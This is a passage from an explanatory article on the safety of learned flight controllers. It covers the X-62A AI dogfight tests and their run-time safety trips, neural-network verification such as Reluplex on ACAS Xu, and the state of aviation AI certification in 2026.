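The training recordings included deliberate departures from controlled flight, with angles of attack above 100 degrees. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method can find a stall boundary that is absent from its training data.

A simple calculation suggests that it can't. Suppose engineers have measurements spread evenly between 0 and 10 degrees and fit a straight line to the pitching moment. Relative to the middle of the data, the variance of the line's prediction at angle α is

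1 + (α − 5)² / 8.33

This averages 2 over the measurements, so ONERA's factor of ten gives a threshold of 20, which the line reaches at about 17.6 degrees. The boundary would be the same for an aircraft that stalls at 12 degrees as for one that stalls at 25, because the data don't distinguish the two. The first could stall without any intervention, and the second would lose more than seven degrees of usable angle of attack.

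ONERA's network is more flexible than a straight line, so its uncertainty should grow faster and put the boundary closer to 10 degrees. Antonakis and Kraïem found that the choice of threshold made little difference for this reason. A boundary just outside the data would protect both aircraft in the example, but only by avoiding unfamiliar conditions in general, and it would keep the second aircraft out of even more of its safe range.

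A smaller numerical experiment in the paper supports this reading. The team removed all the training data from one region. The controller then kept 100 trajectories with random starting points close to the remaining data, even though the region without data was not especially dangerous.

The method could also fail when a dangerous condition resembles the recorded flights. The network's inputs include the aircraft's velocity, rotation rates, attitude and commands, but not ice on the wing or the position of the centre of gravity. If ice lowers the stall angle from 15 degrees to 11, a flight at 12 degrees still resembles the recordings, and the uncertainty stays low. Adding more stall data could also weaken the protection, because the network would become more certain about stalled flight and the boundary would move outwards. This automatic adjustment can be an advantage when engineers expand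 an envelope, as Antonakis and Kraïem say, but it means the engineers set the limit indirectly by choosing which flights to include.

### The fixed rules on airliners

Conventional protection also starts with flight data, but engineers interpret the data. According to Antonakis and Kraïem, engineers in the industry analyse tests to set limits on quantities such as angle of attack, load, speed and bank, then tune separate functions to enforce them. This takes a lot of work, especially for an aircraft with an unusual shape. Another engineer can inspect the resulting numbers, and a test pilot can check them.

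The simplest such function caps the command. If the pilot requests 18 degrees and the cap is 15, the controller receives 15. Autenrieb points out that this ignores how the aircraft moves to the commanded angle. If it goes from 5 to 15 degrees and overshoots by 10% of that change, it will briefly reach 16. Engineers can lower the cap to allow for this, or use a model to shape the command so that the angle rises more gently near the limit.

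A barrier filter still needs that allowance, but makes it explicit. With γ = 2 and an error of up to 3 degrees per second, the filter in the earlier example holds the aircraft at 13.5 degrees, the same steady angle that a fixed cap of 13.5 would give. The filter can react to the aircraft's current motion and use a smaller margin when its model is good, but the fixed cap is easier to test. For an airliner with thorough stall tests and a well-understood controller, the extra performance may not justify a new certification effort. ONERA's approach seems better suited to early tests of an unusual aircraft, when nobody yet knows what limits to set.

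Fixed rules also suit a learned policy in the outer loop. If the policy is in the inner loop, capping its target at 15 degrees ensures little unless someone has shown how closely the policy follows it. A filter on the control-surface commands is then more useful, but its guarantee depends on the modelled effectiveness of those surfaces.

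## The X-62A fighter and its fixed safety limits

In December 2022, learned controllers flew a full-size fighter, the X-62A, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than two decades to imitate the handling of other aircraft. An automatic monitor would disconnect any controller that came close to a fixed limit, and a pilot on board could do the same, so nobody had to prove beforehand that the controllers were safe.

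The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began in 2019. Its controllers, which DARPA calls agents, learned largely from simulated dogfights (close-range air combat). In August 2020 one of them beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA had planned to use small aircraft next but went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

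### From the agent to the control surfaces

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that the ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, as a human pilot does. The F-16's designers gave it little natural stability to make it more manoeuvrable, so it needs a computer to keep it steady. A pilot's stick movement is therefore only a request to that computer. Search, a test pilot, adds that an agent is unlikely to succeed if it moves the control surfaces directly.

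The agents thus flew in the outer loop, where a mistake usually leaves more time to react, and conventional software looked after stability.

The X-62A has more layers than an ordinary F-16:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses stick, rudder and throttle commands |
| Autonomy interface | Sends the aircraft's state to the agent and converts the agent's commands |
| Simulation system | Moves the control surfaces so that the X-62A responds like a chosen aircraft |
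| Safety trips | Compare the flight condition with fixed limits and disconnect the experimental system |
| Original F-16 flight-control computer | Remains on board underneath the simulation system |
| Safety pilot | Can disconnect the experimental system at any time and fly the aircraft |

The autonomy interface came with a modernisation that began around 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. The simulation system is much older. USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, slides from before the upgrade, shows that the system multiplied the pilot's commands by one set of gains and the aircraft's measured motion by another.

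A simple example shows how this changes the way an aircraft handles. Suppose its pitch rate q follows dq/dt = −2q + 4δ, where δ is the elevator deflection. Engineers want it to respond to the stick position s like an aircraft with dq/dt = −3q + 6s. They can command

δ = 1.5 s − 0.25 q

and the two equations become the same. If the real elevator has only half the assumed effect, the result is dq/dt = −2.5q + 3s, and the steady pitch rate for a given stick position is 40% lower than intended. Even the imitation depends on knowing the aircraft.

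According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the X-62A imitated an F-16 in the December 2022 flights. This may have made the agents' task easier, because an imitation layer can correct some of the differences between the real aircraft and the chosen model. An agent trained on a similar model therefore encounters less unfamiliar behavior than it would on an ordinary aircraft.

### What happens at a limit

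The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the monitor checks over 200 limits. Engineers first proved it in the late 1990s, and the 2022 upgrade for AI did not change it. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a safety trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot in ACE. He told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they’re going bad initially", then slowly improve. This is to be expected, since an aircraft in a hard manoeuvre needs time to stop rotating or climb out of a dive, and the limits have to allow for that time.

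The Test Pilot School's slides show a smaller flight envelope with the simulation system engaged than with it switched off. The chart for the engaged system marks limits of 16 degrees angle of attack, 440 knots, 6.8 g upwards and 2.44 g downwards. The exact values may have changed since then, but 16 degrees is far below the 71 degrees at which the simulated F-18 began its spin.

Calspan, one of ACE's industry partners, adds in *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* that the simulation software doesn't replace the original flight-control computer. The aircraft can therefore disconnect the simulation software and recover without it. If the monitor ran inside the agent's program, a single software fault could disable both.

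### A trusted monitor for an untrusted controller

The X-62A uses run-time assurance. An untrusted controller flies the aircraft while a simpler, trusted monitor checks the flight condition. If the aircraft comes too close to a limit, the monitor hands control to a trusted fallback. Unlike a safety filter, this kind of monitor disconnects the controller completely.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar automatic system that already prevents F-16s from hitting the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if that path leads to a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It works without detecting whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere, just as the X-62A's monitor works without information about how an agent chose its commands.

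#### Three conditions

The design works only if the limit triggers early enough, the fallback works from that point, and the sensors are accurate. Each of these conditions can fail in a dive.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above a certain height. It is diving at an angle θ of 30 degrees and a speed V of 250 metres per second. After the monitor triggers, it takes t seconds to disconnect the controller and level the wings, and then the fallback pulls up at n times the force of gravity. The height lost is roughly

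V t sin θ + V² (1 − cos θ) / ((n − 1) g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the height lost before the pull-up, and the second is the height lost during it. With t = 2 seconds and n = 5, the aircraft loses about 463 metres. Engineers might therefore set the trigger at 550 metres above the minimum height.

| Case | True height above the minimum at the trigger (metres) | Height lost (metres) | Outcome |
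|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 550 | 463 | 87 metres to spare |
| Fallback starts one second late | 550 | 588 | 38 metres too low |
| Aircraft can pull only 3 g | 550 | 677 | 127 metres too low |
| Altimeter reads 100 metres too high | 450 | 463 | 13 metres too low |

The third case matters most outside the modelled envelope. The available g depends on how much lift the wing can still produce, which is uncertain near the stall. If the aircraft has already departed controlled flight, it may not be able to pull up. If it can't, the fallback won't recover the aircraft, even if a reliable monitor switches to it promptly.

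Sensor errors can also trigger the wrong response. A faulty altimeter on NASA's second Woodstock glider, which had no monitor of this kind, switched the controller into a landing mode while the glider was stalled. Engineers can add sensors and compare their readings, although sensors of the same design may fail together.

False alarms restrict how cautious the monitor can be. If each of 200 limits triggered falsely once in every 1,000 flight hours, independently of the others, the aircraft would have a false alarm about every five hours. This wastes some time on a test flight, but an unnecessary switch could itself be dangerous in combat or just after take-off.

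#### Predicting the fallback in flight

A fixed limit is simple to check, but engineers have to establish beforehand that the fallback works from anywhere along it. The alternative is to predict the fallback during the flight. Singletary and colleagues calculate a margin for each state x:

m(x) = min [smallest h during the next T seconds, h_b after T seconds]

The value m(x) is calculated as if the aircraft started the fallback now, and it has two parts. The first, h, is the remaining distance to the nearest limit. The second, h_b, is positive or zero if the aircraft ends in a condition where the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely. If m(x) isn't negative, the fallback still works according to the model. In most of the tests, the fallback was a level 180-degree turn.

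The Guardrails system flew on the X-62A in September 2024 with a human pilot, not an agent. It gradually mixes the fallback into the pilot's commands as m(x) shrinks, so it is closer to a safety filter than to the X-62A's trips. During five flights with 14 test points, the pilot tried to break limits on height, position and load.

Guardrails kept the aircraft above its minimum height and out of a closed area, but the measured load briefly went outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by a fraction of a g. In the model, the load follows a command with a simple delay, whereas the real response is more complicated. An error this small is acceptable when the limit is well within what the aircraft can withstand, but it would be more worrying if the limit were close to a stall.

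The Guardrails model also assumes that the angles of attack and sideslip are zero, so it cannot predict a stall or a departure. Singletary and colleagues chose this simplification deliberately and consider it adequate for the limits they tested. After some tests in which the aircraft lost speed rapidly, they suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. Predicting a fallback near the stall would require aerodynamic data that the simpler model does not need.

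### The flights of 2022 and 2023

AFRL counts 12 flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE's agents fought simulated opponents at close range, while agents from AFRL's own programme did so beyond visual range. Engineers could switch agents in minutes, and could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. AFRL credits much of this speed to the design of the safety trips.

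Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes for the Air Force that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The figure is weak evidence of how much any agent improved, but it shows the practical value of a separate monitor. Because the monitor stayed the same, engineers could rewrite the agent repeatedly without redoing the whole safety case.

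Johns Hopkins APL's *AI Piloted Aviation* reports that an agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. Johns Hopkins helped develop the agents. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* instead reports that the X-62A flew at Mach 2. The Air Force's figure is more plausible and is probably the speed at which the two aircraft approached each other. Two fighters flying head-on at 600 miles per hour each would close at 1,200 and cover the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. The magazine also reports that the 21 flights came before the dogfights, while Kohler's account seems to include the dogfights in that total.

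The Air Force says the safety pilots never had to use their disconnect switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how often the automatic trips intervened. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, declined to say who won because the results are classified.

Gray describes every one of the flight tests as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. That is a considerable achievement with software he calls "completely unproven", and it is good evidence that learned agents can be tested in demanding manoeuvres inside known limits. But the safety monitor also prevented any test of learned control beyond those limits, because it would have disconnected an agent heading towards a stall or a spin before anyone could learn whether the agent could recover. The flights also do not show that an agent would be safe without the monitor. That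 is closer to what a certification authority would need to know, and there is no established route to approving such an agent.

Engineers could widen the limits a little at a time, as test pilots do when expanding an envelope. AFRL's *Modified NF-16 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development* suggests that automatic trips would allow "larger and riskier steps" without affecting flight safety. This is reasonable as long as the original flight-control system and the safety pilot can recover the aircraft from the new limit. If they cannot, the monitor no longer protects the aircraft, however quickly it responds.

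### Differences between simulation and flight

After the first flights, Hefron said that the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA didn't give the size or cause of these differences. An AFRL official also said that flying the agents was critical for checking how simulation and flight differ.

Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the early simulations had no rules to stop the agents from overloading the aircraft's structure. An agent could therefore win by making turns that would have damaged a real F-16. The team added these rules before the live flights. The Hürjet's developers had a similar problem with negative g. In both cases, engineers could recognise the fault because they already knew what the aircraft or its pilot could withstand.

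Shield AI, which built some of the agents, gives more detail about the later tests in *Autonomy for the World*. The company trained agents in millions of simulated dogfights per day, against increasingly capable opponents. Before a live flight, each agent had to win more than 90% of the simulated fights it began in an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. Engineers also tested the software on aircraft hardware.

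Shield AI found that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". In early flights, its agent approached the other aircraft too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. Pilots suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no measurements.

This was at least partly a problem with tactics, so we can learn little from it about the simulator's aerodynamic data. The flight rules also left a wide margin for error. According to Shield AI, an engagement had to end if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. The height limit leaves much more room than either pull-up in the example needed. The separation limit is tighter, since two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 1,000 feet in less than 0.6 seconds. Safety in a nose-to-nose pass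 therefore depends mainly on making sure well in advance that the two paths don't cross.

### Live sensors and the F-16s at Eglin

Search explains that in the ACE flights, the agent received the opponent's position and motion directly from the opponent. This information fit in fewer than 100 numbers and avoided the false alarms and lost contacts of real sensors. More recent tests have removed this simplification.

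In April 2026, the Test Pilot School fitted the X-62A with the Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that tracks other aircraft by their heat. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the pod and supplied the agents, reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet in eight flights. The company calls the intercepts successful but doesn't say how many the agents attempted. The tests became public only on 4 August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*).

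The infrared sensor adds a new source of error, which affects some of the aircraft's limits more than others. If the sensor pod loses its target, the agent may turn the wrong way, but the monitor can still measure the X-62A's own speed, load and angle of attack. To enforce a limit on separation, the monitor also needs the other aircraft's position. If the agent and the monitor used the same faulty track, neither would detect an impending collision.

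Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a second, parallel series of tests, which included an agent from another company and "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within operational limits that the user sets. These limits might define a permitted area or a minimum height for a particular mission, whereas most of the older safety trips protect the aircraft itself. The Air Force account reports that the team tested the rules, but not how often the rules intervened or how well they worked.

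The Air Force has also begun to fly agents on more ordinary F-16s. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a programme called VENOM has added hardware and software to several of them. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the first flights in June 2026 checked the modified aircraft and that an agent took control about a month later. DARPA (2026) announced the agent-controlled flights on 16 July.

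DARPA says the modification leaves the jet's core software unchanged, so the F-16's normal flight-control functions presumably still operate beneath the agent. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and uses a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA's announcement doesn't mention a counterpart to the X-62A's 200 trips. If there is none, safety depends more on the pilot noticing a problem and reacting in time, which may be difficult when an agent is manoeuvring hard.

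DARPA's next programme will use the VENOM aircraft to test several agents at once and aims to let human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot to take over after a trip, so its automatic fallback would have to stabilise it, keep it under control beyond the first few seconds, avoid the ground and other traffic, and either resume the mission safely or bring the aircraft home.

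## Verification and certification of neural networks in aircraft

The X-62A's monitor allowed engineers to fly learned agents without proving anything about them. Without a monitor, they would need evidence about the network itself. Tests cover only the inputs tried, but for small networks a computer can sometimes prove a statement about every input in a region. The best-known example is a set of networks that advise uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft.

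### The ACAS Xu networks

An early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified avionics, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks that approximate the table and together need less than three megabytes.

Each network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading and both speeds. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

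Earlier certification work had included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, point out that such tests can't rule out a fault between the tested inputs. They checked properties of this form instead:

for every input in region R, the output is never X

For example, R might contain all encounters with an intruder close by and directly ahead, and X might be "clear of conflict". The program searches for a counterexample, an input in R that produces X. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for the whole region.

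### Splitting a network into linear pieces

The ACAS Xu networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, functions that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear.

Suppose a tiny network turns the angle of attack α into an elevator command u, where a positive command moves the nose up:

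h₁ = max(0, α − 12), h₂ = max(0, α − 13)

u = 2 h₁ − 3 h₂ − 2.5

The property is that the network never commands nose-up at any angle from 10 to 15 degrees. Each ReLU is either off or on, which gives three possible pieces:

| Angle of attack (degrees) | h₁ | h₂ | Command | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | Off | Off | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 12 to 13 | On | Off | 2α − 26.5 | −0.5 |
| 13 to 15 | On | On | 12.5 − α | −0.5 |

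On each piece, the command is a linear function of the angle, so its highest value is at one end. None of these highest values is positive, which proves the property for every angle in the range, including untested ones.

Verification is difficult because each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, each of which can be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex program avoids trying most of them. It starts with a method for solving linear problems, lets some ReLUs temporarily have inconsistent inputs and outputs, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "off" case and an "on" case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest often had only one possible setting.

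Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested in each version |
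| The advice is consistent within a particular region (four properties, one network each) | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | Violated by the one network tested |

The last counterexample confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 violations occurred because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which meant the property was wrong. A verifier can't detect this kind of mistake, so someone still has to decide which properties matter.

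The same method can test how sensitive a network is to small input errors, such as those from noisy sensors. At one of five test points, changes of up to 0.05 in each input could alter the network's advice, but changes of up to 0.025 could not.

Engineers could verify that a learned flight controller never commands nose-up when the angle of attack is above 15 degrees. The proof needs no aerodynamic data because it concerns only the network. It would rule out a policy that commands pitch in the wrong direction, but it wouldn't show that the nose comes down.

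### The reach of verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Newer programs mostly enclose each ReLU between straight lines before they split anything. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number p, then

λ z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ p (z − l) / (p − l)

for any λ between 0 and 1. The program adjusts λ to get the tightest result. In the elevator example, bounding each ReLU separately gives a highest possible command of 3.5, which proves nothing. The straight lines reduce it to 1.1, still positive. If the program then splits the range at 12 degrees, the bound falls to −0.5 and the proof is complete after a single split.

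α,β-CROWN, which combines these two steps on graphics processors, won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. The benchmarks vary enormously in size. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the ACAS Xu networks with 13,000 parameters and an image classifier with 138 million.

The largest number is a little misleading. Checks on image classifiers usually cover small changes to one picture, whereas a useful flight-control property covers a wide range of states. The difficulty also depends on the type of network. The competition's image transformers, relatives of the networks behind chatbots, had only two or three layers because full-size versions are so hard to verify. A flight policy with a dozen inputs and a few layers is much closer to ACAS Xu, so size alone probably won't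 prevent engineers from verifying it.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools. The organisers now require a counterexample to lie exactly inside the stated input region. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside it, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. If a counterexample's output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof.

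The tolerance is necessary because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so two programs can run the same network and get slightly different outputs. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues did not claim that its answers were guaranteed. Rounding errors this small would rarely matter in flight, but they mean that a proof may depend on the software and processor that run the network.

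### Closing the loop

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. They don't show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, a question that Katz and colleagues left open. To answer it, a verifier has to include the aircraft's motion. It works roughly as follows:

1. Begin with a set of possible states, such as every angle of attack from 9 to 11 degrees.
2. Bound all the commands that the network could give in those states.
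3. Use the aircraft model to find a set that encloses every state the aircraft could reach by the next command.
4. Compare this enclosure with the safety limits, then repeat from step 2.

If the enclosure never crosses a limit, neither does the modelled aircraft. If it does, the result may be a false alarm, because the enclosure usually contains states that the aircraft can't reach. The verifier can then divide the starting set into smaller parts or look for a specific flight that breaks the limit.

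#### Why the enclosure grows

Consider the unstable aircraft from the spin examples, with a = b = 1 and a controller that commands u = −3x. With one command every 0.1 seconds, the deviation x changes approximately as

x_next = 1.1 x + 0.1 u

The controller makes this 0.8x, so the deviation shrinks by 20% at each step. But suppose the verifier finds the range of x and the range of u separately and forgets that they are linked. It must then allow for a positive deviation together with a positive command, which the controller would never give. The enclosure grows by 40% at each step instead. Starting from deviations of up to 1 degree either way, the results after one second are:

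| Method | Largest deviation in the enclosure (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.11 |
| Command known to within 0.5 degrees for each x | 0.33 |
| Link between x and u ignored | 29 |

Good verification tools track how the command depends on the state, but they can't remove real uncertainty. If errors in the aerodynamic model could add as much as 3 degrees per second in either direction, even an exact method would give a maximum deviation of about 1.4 degrees after one second.

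When a control surface saturates, even an exact enclosure grows, because feedback can no longer bring neighbouring flights closer together. With the elevator held at its limit, the difference between two flights grows by a factor of e each second, so a range 0.1 degrees wide grows to about 15 degrees in five seconds. Closed-loop proofs are likely to be hardest for upset recovery, which often involves saturated surfaces.

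#### Results from the 2026 competition

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition in which four tools analysed 12 systems with neural-network controllers. One of the tools, CORA from the Technical University of Munich, produced these results among others:

| System | Result | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaching a set height within 5 seconds | Proved | 33 |
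| Airplane staying within position and attitude limits for 2 seconds | Violation found | 7 |
| Spacecraft keeping to a speed limit for 40 seconds | Undecided | 95 |
| Cart balancing a pole | Proved for a smaller starting set | 227 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved | 412 |
| Same robot, trained for robustness | Proved | 2 |

The spacecraft looked stable in simulations, but CORA's enclosure of its possible states grew too large to determine whether it met the specification. For the cart, CORA had to reduce the range of each of the four starting variables to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. Of the two robot controllers, the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points took about 180 times less computing to verify than the other. Training a controller to be easy to verify may be more productive than waiting for a better verifier.

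The result of verifying a neural network can depend on the model of the system around it, as in the collision-avoidance benchmark VerticalCAS. The aircraft descends towards an intruder about 130 feet below it, and the network advises the pilot every second. The benchmark requires a vertical separation of more than 100 feet for the next ten seconds. If the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the verification tool CORA proves the property for an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second. For the same network, CORA finds a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration.

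This violation isn't necessarily dangerous, because a near collision requires the two aircraft to be close both horizontally and vertically, and they are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the ten seconds end.

None of the 12 systems is an F-16 or any other aircraft with a table of aerodynamic coefficients. In the airplane benchmark, the network sets the forces and moments directly, including the aerodynamic ones, so the airplane can't stall or lose elevator effectiveness. The benchmark is a reasonable test of whether a tool can handle 12 state variables, but it provides little evidence about flight near the edge of the envelope.

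### A proof about the modelled aircraft

A closed-loop proof shows that an aircraft stays within its limits from every starting state in a set, provided that the aircraft never differs from its model by more than a specified bound. The proof therefore applies to the real aircraft only where data support that bound.

Suppose the deviation x follows dx/dt = x + bu, where u is the elevator command and wind-tunnel tests put the elevator's effect b between 0.8 and 1.2. With u = −3x, the deviation always shrinks, since dx/dt is between −1.4x and −2.6x. If a stall removes 66% of the elevator's effect, as it did for the rudder of NASA's airliner model at an angle of attack of 30 degrees, b falls from 1 to 0.34. Then dx/dt is −0.02x, and the deviation barely shrinks. With a 70% loss, it grows. The first calculation was correct, but it assumed that b would stay between 0.8 and 1.2, which is false in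 the stall.

In one benchmark from the 2025 competition, the task is to prove that a small quadrotor is stable under a neural-network controller. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a second neural network trained to approximate them, so that the only nonlinearities are ReLUs. The proof therefore covers an approximation of a model, and before applying it to a real quadrotor, engineers would have to bound both the second network's error in approximating the equations and the equations' error in describing the quadrotor.

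Despite this argument, closed-loop proofs can still be useful outside well-tested conditions. Engineers can limit the assumed bound D to the modelled envelope and then prove that the enclosure never reaches the envelope's edge. The proof needs no data from outside the envelope, because an aircraft that starts inside can't leave without first crossing the edge, and the bound holds until then.

A proof that a learned flight controller is safe holds only for gusts and failures no larger than those it assumes. An aircraft that begins in a spin is usually already outside the modelled envelope. Verification can show that a learned spin-recovery policy works on the simulated aircraft from every starting state in a region, which is better than testing only some of them, but it provides no new information about how the real aircraft behaves in a spin.

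### Flying until something fails

If engineers can't get the proof from a model, they could fly the real aircraft and count failures. For large airliners, authorities generally expect a system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Suppose failures occur at random at a rate r per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). With 95% confidence, r is no higher than the rate at which this probability would be 5%:

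e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

To show a failure rate of one per billion hours, the aircraft would have to fly three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years. If one failure occurred, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. Changing the software could also invalidate earlier evidence, and engineers on the X-62A changed it between most flights.

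A thousand processors, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could simulate the required three billion flight hours in 125 days. But the test would count failures of the simulated aircraft, so its result would depend on the same aerodynamic data as a proof.

Engineers can also reduce the total test time by testing the dangerous situation directly. If upsets happen once in a million flight hours, a controller allowed one failure per billion hours can fail in at most one upset in a thousand. Showing this would take 3,000 successful recoveries in a row, which is far more practical than three billion flight hours, especially with scale models. Engineers would still need a good estimate of how often upsets happen, and the test upsets would have to resemble real ones. Gentle stalls would provide little evidence about recovery from a flat spin. Scale models would also have to fail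 in the same situations as the full-size aircraft, which isn't certain near the stall.

### Standards and rules in late 2026

Conventional certification relies on a disciplined development process rather than on measuring very low failure rates for software. Engineers write requirements, design software to meet them and trace each part of the code back to a requirement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes existing standards as insufficient for AI because AI shifts development from requirements to data. Engineers can't trace individual weights in a trained network back to particular requirements.

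The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on this problem since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides from an FAA technical meeting in August 2025, describes the committee's draft guideline. Its first issue has several limits that exclude most of the controllers in the earlier examples:

| Limit in the draft | Consequence for learned flight control |
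|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | Policies trained by reinforcement learning have to wait for the second issue |
| Training must finish before use | A controller can't learn in flight |
| Nothing above assurance level C | Functions whose failure could be catastrophic are excluded |

Assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. An inner-loop controller on an airliner would normally need level A. The draft could therefore support a network that advises a pilot, but not one that moves the control surfaces without independent protection.

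The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot. In August 2025 it hoped to publish the guideline in June 2026, but EUROCAE lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The FAA's invitation to present the draft shows that the agency is following the work but doesn't commit it to accepting the result.

The European regulator EASA has moved further towards binding rules. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

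EASA's proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which leaves most requirements for civil aviation to aviation law. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), duties for high-risk AI safety components in products under such sector-specific laws begin on 2 August 2028.

Reinforcement learning appears only in a less formal document, EASA's concept paper. In June 2026, EASA released a new version of the paper for a ten-week consultation. The new version adds what EASA calls Level 3 AI, or advanced automation, and is the first EASA guidance to cover reinforcement learning, which was used to train most of the policies described earlier. The guidance is still in consultation, and an approved aircraft is still some way off.

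The first neural networks approved for aircraft may well be used for perception rather than control. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions a system for detecting other air traffic, which EASA thought it might certify in early 2026. If such a system misses an aircraft, the pilot, air traffic control or other systems can still notice it, whereas an inner-loop controller that fails near the stall may leave no time for anyone to act.

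Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as considering "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track how they reach decisions. A Reluplex-style proof addresses part of this concern because it can guarantee that a network never gives certain advice, but it doesn't explain why the network gives any particular answer.

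Military aircraft have their own approval process but face a similar difficulty. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that Col. James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, said at a briefing on the X-62A dogfights of 2023 that there was currently no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The published drafts suggest that this was still broadly true in late 2026 for a network in the inner loop of a civil aircraft.

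### Inputs outside the declared domain

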